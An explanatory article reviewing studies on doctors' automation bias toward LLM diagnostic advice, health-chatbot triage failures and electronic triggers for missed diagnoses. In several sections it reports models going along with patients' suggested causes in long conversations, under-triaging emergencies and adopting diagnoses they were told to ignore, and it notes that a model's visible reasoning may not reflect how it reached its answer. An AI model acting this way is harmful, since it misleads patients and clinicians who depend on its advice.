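### A traffic light beside the advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested a warning signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial posted in June 2026. Seventy-two doctors with training in LLMs diagnosed six vignettes and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation on each. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the recommendations.

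The control group saw only the recommendations. For the other group, the panel also showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Below that, the panel showed a warning specific to the case, with a numerical rating and a red, orange or green light.

Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour of the light. Under the trial's registered plan, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, green if it was 100%, and orange otherwise.

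Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the group's earlier trial, which scored the same parts of the answer, flawed advice had lowered doctors' scores by 14.0 points, so the warnings may recover about half of such a loss. This is only a rough comparison, because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

Every doctor in the treatment group saw both the accuracy figure and the light, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Because the accuracy figure was the same in every case, it could make doctors more careful in general, but only the light could help them identify which recommendations to distrust.

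### Did the gain come from the flawed cases?

The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases. If the warnings didn't affect scores on the three cases with sound advice, they raised scores on the three with flawed advice by about 15 points. The gain with flawed advice could have been larger if the warnings lowered scores where the advice was sound. Or the lights may have prompted doctors to work more carefully on every case.

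These possibilities matter because real advice is wrong less than half the time. The hypothetical doctors in the break-even calculation are right 90% of the time when the AI is right and 45% of the time when it is wrong. Suppose a warning system raises the 45% to 65% but also makes them doubt some good advice, so the 90% falls to 87%.

If half of the advice is wrong, as in the trial, the warnings raise clinicians' accuracy from 67.5% to 76%. If only a tenth is wrong, they lower it from 85.5% to 84.8%. The same warning system would therefore look like a clear success in a trial with planted errors but slightly reduce accuracy in a clinic where errors are rarer. A hospital considering one should ask for separate results for cases in which the AI's advice was correct.

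### When the light is wrong

The traffic light is itself an automated system, and doctors can rely on it too much. A red light on sound advice may lead a doctor to discard a correct diagnosis, and a green light on bad advice may stop the doctor from looking for a different one. Green requires complete confidence from all three models, which guards against the second mistake, and the panel kept its standard safety warning even when the light was green. But a wrong recommendation that the models rated highly, though not with complete confidence, would get an orange light, as most sound advice probably would.

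The rule for red also compares the models' confidence with ChatGPT's accuracy on tests, which is a different measure. If ChatGPT is right 90% of the time on the tests and the three models' confidence is 95% on almost everything, the light will almost never be red. Averaging the models' confidence helps if one model is overconfident, but not if all three are.

The models may also detect the errors that researchers planted in the trial more easily than real ones. In a hospital, the mistake would be ChatGPT's own, and one of the three models rating it would be GPT-5.1, which might well make the same mistake. The other two models come from different companies, but they could also miss it, for example when a rare disease closely resembles a common one.

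False alarms would become more common too. Suppose the light is red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of sound ones. When half of the recommendations are wrong, 89% of red lights are justified. When one in 20 is wrong, only 30% of red lights are justified, and doctors may learn to ignore the light.

### Should the doctor or the AI go first?

Doctors can be asked to record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, so that they don't anchor on it when forming theirs. The evidence that this leads to better diagnoses is mixed.

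In the trial by Everett and colleagues, 27 doctors consulted GPT-4 from the start of each case. Another 43 wrote their own answers first, then pasted them into the system with the case. Both groups could see a summary of where the doctor and GPT-4 agreed and disagreed, with criticisms of each diagnosis. Their overall scores did not differ significantly, although the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the doctors who consulted GPT-4 from the start scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

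This result favours showing the AI's answer first, but the trial did not test whether doctors catch the AI's errors. The researchers planted no errors, and GPT-4 scored well on its own, so doctors who followed it closely would usually do well.

If doctors answer before seeing the AI's advice, we can see what the advice changed. After these doctors consulted GPT-4, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. A hospital that recorded its doctors' answers before and after the advice could find out whether the AI was improving their decisions, and for which patients it was making them worse.

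In the skin study by Xu and colleagues, when the AI was wrong, both lay people and family doctors did worse if they saw its answer before making up their own minds. Over all the photographs, the order made no significant difference to final accuracy. The comparison was slightly uneven, because participants who saw the AI's answer first made their final decision with it hidden, while the others could still see it.

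If the doctor answers first, that answer can influence the AI's. In 58 cases, Everett and colleagues checked whether GPT-4's own list of diagnoses included the doctor's three. All three appeared in 48% of cases when the doctor had pasted them in, compared with 3% when GPT-4 had not seen them. The pasted diagnoses seem to have influenced what GPT-4 listed, even though the researchers had instructed it to disregard the doctor's answer.

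Software could avoid both problems by saving the doctor's answer, sending the model only the case, and then showing the two answers side by side.

### Do explanations expose errors?

When an AI explains its diagnosis, doctors can check the explanation for errors. One doctor in the trial by Everett and colleagues noticed that GPT-4's analysis mentioned a fever, although the patient's temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual cut-off for fever of 100.4°F. If GPT-4 had given only a diagnosis, the doctor could not have seen that mistake.

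Early results on explaining AI advice to clinicians were discouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on using LLMs for second opinions, cites a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. LLMs can give written explanations, which are easier to check than pictures, but the paper also cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that LLM explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained substantial errors.

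The form of an AI's explanation may affect whether clinicians catch its errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice, mistakes included, in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

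| Form of advice | GPT-4's first answer right | Radiologists' gain over no AI (points) | Wrong first answers that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation that accompanied the wrong diagnosis was itself correct.

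Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors recognise when GPT-4 is wrong, but their figures only partly support this. Radiologists followed wrong answers about as often when they saw the reasoning as when they saw only a diagnosis, so the reasoning does not seem to have helped them catch more errors.

Some of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from better advice. GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of 20 cases correctly when asked to reason step by step, compared with 15 otherwise, and one extra correct answer can raise the radiologists' scores by up to five percentage points. Radiologists who were shown the step-by-step reasoning still did better after a statistical adjustment for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But the benefit was no longer significant when the researchers counted only cases where all three forms of advice were equally right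 or wrong. This comparison is strict because it leaves out the cases where the form of the advice made the most difference.

Explanations helped the family doctors in the skin study less. Their accuracy rose by 17.7 percentage points with an LLM's explanation and by 25.8 with only the AI's answer and a confidence score, although the difference was not statistically significant. The explanations did bring the doctors' confidence closer in line with their accuracy, even when the AI was wrong. This could be useful because a doctor who is rightly unsure of a diagnosis may order another test.

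In the skin study, the LLM justified an answer that another model had chosen, while in the radiology study GPT-4 gave reasoning that led to its own diagnosis. Even so, Spitzer and colleagues warn that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that visible reasoning can make a model seem to know more than its user and so encourage deference. Doctors should therefore check an explanation against the patient, as the doctor who noticed the normal temperature did, rather than judge it by how well it reads.

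### Making the doctor stop and think

Cognitive forcing means interrupting someone's quick judgement to make them think the problem through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, traces the idea to medicine and aviation. Its examples include checklists, a "diagnostic time-out", and a rule that doctors must name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. An AI system could require the doctor to commit to an answer before seeing its advice, or to state which of the patient's symptoms the suggested diagnosis does not explain.

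The best-known experiment with AI, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance significantly more than simple explanations did, though the participants were not clinicians. People tended to like and trust a system less when they performed better with it, and they often found the designs that most reduced over-reliance frustrating or cumbersome. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others, though they may need the help least.

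Medical evidence on how much longer doctors take when they answer before seeing AI advice comes mostly from Everett and colleagues. Doctors who answered before consulting GPT-4 averaged 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw its answer first. That difference was not significant, but it grew to 92 seconds after the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions in every case. An extra 92 seconds per patient would add about half an hour to a day with 20 patients.

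The extra work did not seem to annoy these doctors. Of those who answered first, 98% enjoyed working with the tool and 95% said they would use it in their daily job. But they had volunteered for a paid study of AI. All six doctors who did not follow the instructions were in this group, and some had pasted in the case without their own answers. In a busy clinic, more doctors might skip the step or enter a careless answer to get past it.

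Requiring doctors to write down contrary evidence does not fully protect against AI errors either. In the first trial by Qazi and colleagues, doctors earned points for listing the findings against each diagnosis, but flawed advice still lowered their scores. They could have taken those findings from the flawed advice. Every participant had the same task, so the trial did not test whether listing contrary findings reduced the harm.

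Committing to an answer first can also backfire if the AI makes the same mistake. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted self-diagnosis, describes an experiment in which pathologists estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour. When the AI's advice matched a pathologist's wrong estimate, it reinforced the error, an effect the researchers called "false confirmation". Time pressure weakened the effect.

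A doctor who has already decided may also ignore good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which diagnostic suggestions significantly improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested both orders with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice found it less useful. Answering first may protect doctors from bad advice partly by making them less responsive to all advice.

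One possible compromise is for the doctor to make a diagnosis first and the AI to then point out other conditions to consider. According to Zewe, the skin study's results suggest this approach. The doctor would have something new to think about even when the AI agreed, which might reduce false confirmation. This needs testing, since listing alternatives for every patient could also lead to many unnecessary tests.

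### One answer or a ranked list?

A list of possible diagnoses reminds the doctor that the first may be wrong, and for several years US regulators treated lists as the safer design. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as medical devices. In 2016 Congress exempted software that gives recommendations to health professionals, provided that they can independently review the basis for the recommendations and do not have to rely primarily on them. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or heart signals, so AI that reads mammograms or ECGs is still a medical device.

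The FDA warned in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), its guidance on the exemption, that automation bias may be more likely when software gives "a single, specific, selected output" than when it gives a list of options. Software could qualify for the exemption if it offered a ranked list of diagnoses, but not if it gave one specific diagnosis. The evidence behind this was thin. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article from an aerospace institute.

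The radiology experiment suggests the opposite. Radiologists who saw a ranked list followed a wrong first answer at least twice as often as those who saw a single diagnosis. GPT-4's first answer was wrong in seven of the 20 list cases, and in three of those the right diagnosis was lower on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering anything not on it. If so, a list would encourage premature closure instead of preventing it.

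However, this comparison has a serious weakness because GPT-4 made more mistakes when it produced lists, so the radiologists were responding to wrong answers on partly different cases. If radiologists also tend to make the same mistakes on the additional cases, they would often agree with GPT-4 whatever the format. A fairer test would show the same wrong diagnosis alone to some doctors and at the top of a list to others.

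The FDA relaxed its policy in January 2026 with *Clinical Decision Support Software*. Software that gives one specific diagnosis still does not qualify for the exemption, but the agency does not intend to enforce its device requirements if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. One example is software that uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results to suggest a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", which a professional then reviews and finalises.

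Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), another law firm's commentary, points out that the revision does not define how developers should decide that only one recommendation is clinically appropriate. If the software itself determines which alternatives are improbable, it would leave out a rare disease whenever it confidently mistook that disease for a common one, and the doctor would not see the correct diagnosis among its recommendations.

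The FDA is still concerned about automation bias and now considers it when deciding whether a doctor can independently review the software's advice. The FDA presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) explains that automation bias increases in urgent situations because there is too little time to consider other information. Software for time-critical decisions, such as a stroke or sepsis alarm, therefore remains a regulated device.

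For exempt software, the agency also recommends showing doctors when data are missing or unexpected. This is a sensible addition to an explanation, because a doctor who sees that the AI had no examination findings knows to consider those findings separately.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but the Act does not require a traffic light, a list or any other particular design. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. High-risk systems include AI medical devices that need an independent body's assessment before sale.

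As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these requirements to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that until as late as August 2028.

### What happens when the patient comes back?

The experiments with clinicians all tested a diagnosis made in one sitting, and most of the measures would do little at a return visit. A traffic light rates a recommendation based on what doctors knew at the first visit. If nobody enters the new symptoms, an earlier orange or green light may only make the old diagnosis look better supported. An explanation has the same limitation because it is also based on the earlier facts.

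Having doctors make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's is also much less useful when a patient returns, because the AI's earlier diagnosis is already in the notes. A colleague who hasn't read the notes could still give an independent opinion, but few clinics can spare one for every returning patient.

Cognitive forcing is easier to adapt. When a patient returns with the same complaint, the software could prompt the doctor to enter anything that has happened since the last visit that they would not have expected from the diagnosis, and require an answer before carrying the diagnosis forward. None of these trials tested such a prompt. It would also miss patients who go to a different clinic, and only a later review of their records might identify them.

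| Measure | Evidence | Size of effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure and traffic light | Randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, 72 doctors | Score 7.6 points higher | Half of the advice was wrong, and the errors were planted |
| Doctor answers before seeing the AI's advice | Everett and colleagues, 70 doctors; Xu and colleagues, 153 doctors | No significant difference in overall accuracy | May make doctors ignore good advice, and can steer the AI |
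| Step-by-step reasoning | Spitzer and colleagues, 101 radiologists | 7.2 points more accurate than with a single diagnosis | GPT-4 was also right more often, and radiologists followed its errors about as often |
| Ranked list instead of one answer | Spitzer and colleagues | Gain of 2.5 points over no AI, against 5.0 for one answer | GPT-4 was wrong on different cases in each format |
| Cognitive forcing | *To Trust or to Think*, not in clinicians | Significantly less over-reliance than with explanations | Takes effort, and people often find it frustrating |

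## What should a health chatbot do when symptoms persist?

If symptoms last longer than a chatbot's diagnosis would explain, the chatbot should reassess them without relying on its earlier answer and, in most cases, send the patient to a clinician. A patient at home has no doctor checking the advice, so these safeguards have to be built into the chatbot. Researchers have mostly tested whether chatbots give the right advice about a single description of an illness, which is an easier task.

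### ChatGPT Health and two kinds of emergency

In February 2026, a month after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, *Nature Medicine* published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). The study tested the service's triage, or advice on how urgently to seek care, using 30 scenarios written by clinicians. Each scenario had one version with only symptoms and history, and another that added findings such as test results.

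The researchers ran each of the 60 vignettes 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care, and whether family or friends had played the symptoms down. ChatGPT Health had to choose whether the patient should stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to an emergency department now. Three physicians had set the correct answers using clinical guidelines.

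ChatGPT Health recommended care within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of the 64 responses to clear emergencies (51.6%). This is under-triage, which means advising less urgent care than the patient needs. But all 64 responses came from just two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous buildup of acids in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health never under-triaged in a separate set of 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta.

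In the asthma case, the chatbot described a raised carbon dioxide level as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", then discounted it, partly because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, said in the broadcaster OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the problem lay in more complicated cases with an "element of time". The danger shows in how the illness changes, over hours in an asthma attack and over months in a missed cancer.

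In borderline cases, ChatGPT Health's advice also shifted more often when family or friends had minimised the symptoms (13.3% of the time, compared with 3.3% otherwise). Nearly all the shifted advice was still clinically acceptable.

OpenAI objected to the study's design. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company also argued that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and said it was still improving the model before a wider release.

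### The same cases with newer models

A retest gives OpenAI's objection some support. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 vignettes to six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They could not test ChatGPT Health because OpenAI does not offer it in Australia, where they work.

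With the original prompt, the six models under-triaged the emergency vignettes in 17% of responses. The retest left out the 16 variations, so the closest comparison for ChatGPT Health is its result on the four vignettes in their basic form, where it made one error (25%). Under-triage rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer in prose, but fell to 21% when the models had to answer those same messages with a single letter.

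Every prose answer graded as under-triage told the patient to get seen the same day. Many added that the patient should go to the emergency department if, for example, a ketone test came back high. The LLM graders had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore such conditions, so they recorded this advice as care within 24 to 48 hours. A doctor who checked some of the grading also disagreed that the asthma patient needed to go to an emergency department.

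The retest does not prove that the models were safe. The models generated a new answer for each format, so the researchers could not separate changes in the advice from changes in how it was scored. But in 60% of all the prose answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient had to check or report, and 37% asked the patient a question. The test ended before anyone could reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues say the most important experiment missing from this literature is a test with several turns and scripted patient answers.

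Results also vary greatly with the cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a November 2026 test on respiratory questions, found that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4.7% of responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. For high-risk cases, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%.

### Harm from what the advice leaves out

A chatbot can delay a diagnosis by leaving out a test or a follow-up date, even if nothing it recommends is wrong. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents NOHARM, a benchmark that measures both harmful recommendations and harmful omissions. It uses 100 real cases that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford for written advice. For each case, three doctors rated a long list of possible actions by how much harm could come from taking or omitting them.

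Across 20 LLMs and four clinical tools that search medical references, following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing carried a risk of severe harm in 37% of cases, which is higher than the rate for even the worst system.

In the first version of the benchmark, released in December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 11.8 severe errors per 100 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 13.1 and GPT-5 made 14.5, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Newer models have since replaced all three.

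Wu and colleagues warn that their automatic grader was strict, often counting an omission when an answer implied an action without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. A doctor reading the advice might supply those steps, but a patient might not know to go back if the cough is still there in three weeks, so the same omission could matter more in a chatbot's answer.

*IatroBench* (2026) found a similar imbalance in six models. GPT-5.2, for example, averaged 1.13 on the benchmark's scale for harm by omission and 0.09 for harm by commission. A chatbot that avoids saying anything dangerous can still harm patients by leaving out what they need to know.

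### How 75% accuracy became an 80% failure rate

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, April 2026), a study from the hospital group Mass General Brigham, tested 21 LLMs on 29 teaching cases. Each case began with the patient's symptoms and added examination findings and test results later. Failure rates on differential diagnosis often exceeded 80%. With all the facts, however, the models named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*.

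The high failure rate is due in large part to the scoring. For each question, the model had to select every option that applied, and it failed if it missed one or included an incorrect one. With partial credit, accuracy on differential diagnosis was about 75%, according to a commentary on the website Peter Attia MD.

Both figures can be true. Suppose a question has six options and a model judges each one correctly 75% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all six right with probability 0.75⁶ ≈ 0.18, so it fails about 82% of such questions.

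Rao and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that the models settled on a single answer too early. The failure rate cannot establish this, because a list counts as a failure whether it has one condition too many or one too few. The researchers also left the models' optional reasoning settings off, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

When a model failed on the differential diagnosis, the staged evaluation still gave it the next set of findings, which could help it correct the error. A patient using a chatbot at home gets an examination or a blood test only if somebody decides that one is needed.

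### Conversations that last for weeks

Testing whether a chatbot keeps repeating an old diagnosis takes more than one question, because the chatbot has no earlier diagnosis to repeat when it answers the first. In Scott Winters's case, the alleged delay developed over more than five weeks of messages. The most similar experiments use conversations with several turns, and most suggest that models become less reliable as a conversation goes on.

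*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) turned multiple-choice medical questions into conversations by suggesting the possible answers one at a time. On difficult cases from the JAMA journals, GPT-5.2's score for defending a correct diagnosis was only 2.3 percentage points lower than when it saw all the options together. When the correct response was "none of the above", its score fell by 29.5 points. Across the 17 models, those that gave up "none of the above" accepted right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate. A patient who proposes a new cause every few days might therefore get a chatbot to agree with one of them.

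*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested GPT-5 on real threads of patients' questions and found that its average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first answer to 59.0 on later ones. Later questions may be harder, which could explain some of the fall.

Winters's lawyers allege that warnings to see a doctor also faded, but the experimental evidence on this is indirect. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested models with users who said they would treat themselves, and found that a safe first answer did not guarantee safe later ones. It scored any answer that gave usable drug instructions as unsafe, even if the answer included a warning, so a chatbot could fail while still repeating its warning throughout the conversation.

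In the longest of these tests, models tended to show concern late rather than show less of it over time. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) tested 15 models on 30 days of messages from a user with worsening delusions. Claude Haiku 4.5 began treating the delusions as a clinical problem on day 3, and two versions of GPT-5.1 did so on days 7 and 14. Six models did so only on day 21 or later, and four never did. Escalating delusions become more obvious over time, but a cough that has lasted a month may sound the same as it did in the first week, so its duration may be the only new evidence.

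None of these experiments measured how often a chatbot recommends seeing a doctor when an ordinary physical symptom lasts for weeks. Two newer designs could be adapted to do so. *ResidencyRL* (2026) used simulated patients who each made three consecutive visits. *Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026) gave a model new facts at a series of checkpoints and measured whether the model responded as soon as they mattered. That design hid the model's earlier answers from it, so a study of delayed diagnosis would have to show some models their earlier answers and compare the results.

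### What to build into the chatbot

The simplest measure is to record the date each symptom began and the date of every change, because "still dizzy" means something different on day 30 than on day 3. ChatGPT's memory can already carry details from one chat to another, but a stored label such as "dysautonomia" does not replace a dated list of symptoms. Ramaswamy and colleagues propose that emergency detection should follow an illness over time, but their study did not test a way to do this.

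When the chatbot reassures a patient, it should also give a date by which the symptom should be gone. It could say that a cough should clear by 20 March and that the patient should see a GP if it hasn't, even if it is no worse. GPs already do this and call it safety-netting. The models in the retest sometimes gave a short-term version, such as "if the tightness returns within four hours, go now", but the patient had to remember it. Software could store the date where the model cannot change it, because a model that explains each relapse as part of recovery could also keep postponing the date.

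When the date arrives, or when the patient next opens the chatbot for any reason, the chatbot should ask whether the symptom has gone. A patient who returns with a question about diet may not mention that the dizziness never stopped. If the patient doesn't reply, the chatbot should not record a recovery, since the patient could be in hospital. Emergency departments already have nurses follow up with discharged patients. None of the experiments above tried expiry dates or check-ins, so for chatbots both are best treated as proposals.

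If the symptom persists, a model should reassess it without seeing the chatbot's earlier diagnosis, because models can adopt a diagnosis they are shown, an effect called content steering. The software would send the model only the dated symptoms, any test results and any diagnoses clinicians have confirmed, then compare the new answer with the old one. Researchers have tested parts of this idea, with mixed results.

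*MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), a benchmark from the clinical software company Cortico Health Technologies, found no consistent effect from telling seven models that the clinician's working diagnosis was a benign condition. But the models were given that diagnosis in a single sentence about a new patient, which is a weaker influence than weeks of conversation, and the test could have missed a moderate effect on any one model. Using a different model to reassess persistent symptoms may help. In the NOHARM study, answers scored 2.6 percentage points higher on average when a different model reviewed them than when the same model did.

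Red-flag symptoms should trigger escalation whatever the earlier conclusion was. The asthma vignette shows why this check should be separate from the diagnosis, since ChatGPT Health identified the danger but then gave reasons to discount it. OpenAI has deployed a safeguard of this kind for suicidal thoughts, a banner with a link to a crisis line, but Ramaswamy and colleagues found it unreliable. It appeared for only four of 14 vignettes. For a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, it appeared all 16 times when he gave only his symptoms but never when he added normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on the danger.

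Finally, the chatbot should give the patient a one-page summary for the clinician, listing when each symptom began, how it has changed, what the patient can no longer do and which remedies have failed. A GP applying Jess's Rule could then take account of the weeks before the first appointment. The chatbot's own diagnosis should come last, marked as unconfirmed, or the summary will pass on a label that still needs checking. The chatbot studies above did not test this proposal either. Clinicians might not use even a good summary. In a randomised trial within the NOHARM study, the 101 doctors often left out appropriate steps that GPT-5.4 had suggested.

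### Would it send everyone to the doctor?

The main objection to these measures is that a chatbot that repeatedly advises more urgent care will fill clinics with healthy people and lead users to ignore it. Over-triage, advising more urgent care than a patient needs, is already common. ChatGPT Health over-triaged in 83 of 128 responses to non-urgent cases (64.8%), though it mostly advised a routine appointment and never an emergency department visit. But in the respiratory test, the three models over-triaged in only 5.3% to 7.3% of responses.

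MedSafe-Dx measured both kinds of error in 20 models, using 900 synthetic patients. Five of them show the trade-off.

| Model | Serious cases missed | Benign cases escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.2% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.0% | 40.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.4% | 6.9% |

The two weakest models raised fewer false alarms but missed far more serious illness. However, a model can raise fewer false alarms without missing more serious illness. Claude Opus 5.5 escalated far fewer benign cases than the older GPT-5.2 and missed about as many serious ones. The exact figures deserve some caution because AI models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, helped write the rules for the correct answers and check them, and because the patients' descriptions gave no time course.

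The number of false alarms depends on how common serious illness is among the chatbot's users. If 30 of 1,000 users are seriously ill, a chatbot with Claude Opus 5.5's error rates would escalate about 29 of them and 269 of the others, or about nine false alarms for each serious case. If three of the 1,000 are seriously ill, there would be about 94 false alarms for each serious case. Nobody in these tests had to act on the advice, so the tests cannot show how many people would make an appointment or when they would start ignoring the advice.

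Better information can reduce false alarms. When the non-urgent vignettes included findings such as vital signs and test results, ChatGPT Health's over-triage fell from 95.3% to 34.4%. A chatbot could ask for a temperature or a pulse before deciding. These findings did not help with the emergencies. Under-triage was slightly higher when they were included, though the difference could be due to chance.

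Waiting for the expiry date also reduces the number of appointments. In the invented example used earlier for Bayes' rule, sending all 18,350 reassured people to a doctor at once would take about 61 appointments for each of the 300 serious cases. Sending only the 2,090 who still had symptoms after four weeks would take about seven for each serious case found. However, 285 seriously ill people would wait four weeks and the other 15 would be missed, so a red flag has to override the date.

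## Can software find the diagnoses that were missed?

Some wrong diagnoses get past every safeguard during the visit, but the patient's record may still show that something went wrong. For example, a hospital might admit the patient as an emergency a week after a doctor reassured them. An electronic trigger is a rule or model that searches health records for patterns that suggest a missed or delayed diagnosis. Triggers catch only some errors and flag many visits without errors, but they work even when the doctor has no doubts.

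### From a suspicious pattern to a phone call

A health service starts by defining a pattern, such as an unplanned hospital admission soon after a clinic visit or an abnormal test result that nobody has followed up. The US Veterans Health Administration has looked for delays after six kinds of abnormal result that can point to cancer, including those from mammograms and tests for blood in the stool, according to *Medical Home Implementation and Follow-Up of Cancer-Related Abnormal Test Results*.

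Software then searches the records for the pattern, and a clinician reads the ones it flags, because the pattern can appear without a diagnostic error. For example, the admission may have been for a broken leg, or the patient may have declined a colonoscopy. Researchers often use a form called the Revised Safer Dx Instrument for this review. The reviewer rates 12 statements about the diagnostic process from 1 to 7 and then judges whether an error occurred (Khan, Bradford and colleagues, 2025, *Two decades of diagnostic safety research*).

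Finally, someone contacts the patient or the patient's doctor. Without this step, a clinic may learn from its mistakes, but the patient whose record it found will wait just as long for a diagnosis.

Hardeep Singh and colleagues tried the first three steps on a year of primary-care visits at two large American health systems. Their triggers flagged visits that were followed within two weeks by an unplanned admission or an unscheduled return visit. Reviewers found a diagnostic error in about 21% of the records flagged for an admission and 5% of those flagged for a return visit, compared with 2% of unflagged records. *Accuracy of the Safer Dx Instrument to Identify Diagnostic Errors* reports that at least two people reviewed each of 1,169 records at the veterans' site.

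Even at a 2% error rate, unflagged visits can contain most of the errors, because nearly all visits are unflagged. If the admission trigger flagged 1,000 of 100,000 visits, reviewers would find about 210 errors among them, but the other 99,000 visits would contain about 1,980. The trigger would miss about nine in ten errors, even though reviewers using it would find about ten times as many errors per record as they would by reading records at random.

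Triggers based on test results tend to be more accurate. In *Implementation of Electronic Triggers to Identify Diagnostic Errors in Emergency Departments*, reviewers confirmed a missed opportunity in 52.4% of records flagged for a test result, compared with 23.0% of those flagged for a return to hospital. By looking for abnormal results without follow-up, a clinic can also find patients before they get worse, whereas an emergency admission often means that harm has begun.

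In a randomised trial with 72 primary-care clinicians, Daniel Murphy and colleagues tested whether contacting doctors helps. Their software triggers searched records for patients who had possible signs of lung, colorectal or prostate cancer but no follow-up. For half of the clinicians, the researchers checked the flagged records and sent a secure email, then phoned if necessary. By the final review, 73% of these clinicians' flagged patients had received a diagnostic evaluation, against 52% in the control group. For patients flagged by the colorectal trigger, the median wait was 104 days, against 200 in the control group. The trial measured how soon patients were evaluated, so it does not show how many cancers doctors found earlier or whether anyone lived longer.

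In a second randomised trial, described in the review *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, alerts began with an email, then escalated to a phone call and then to the clinical director. This also made follow-up more timely, but the improvement was smaller than it might have been because some clinicians did not respond. Somebody therefore has to be responsible for a flagged patient until the test is done.

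### What machine learning and LLMs add

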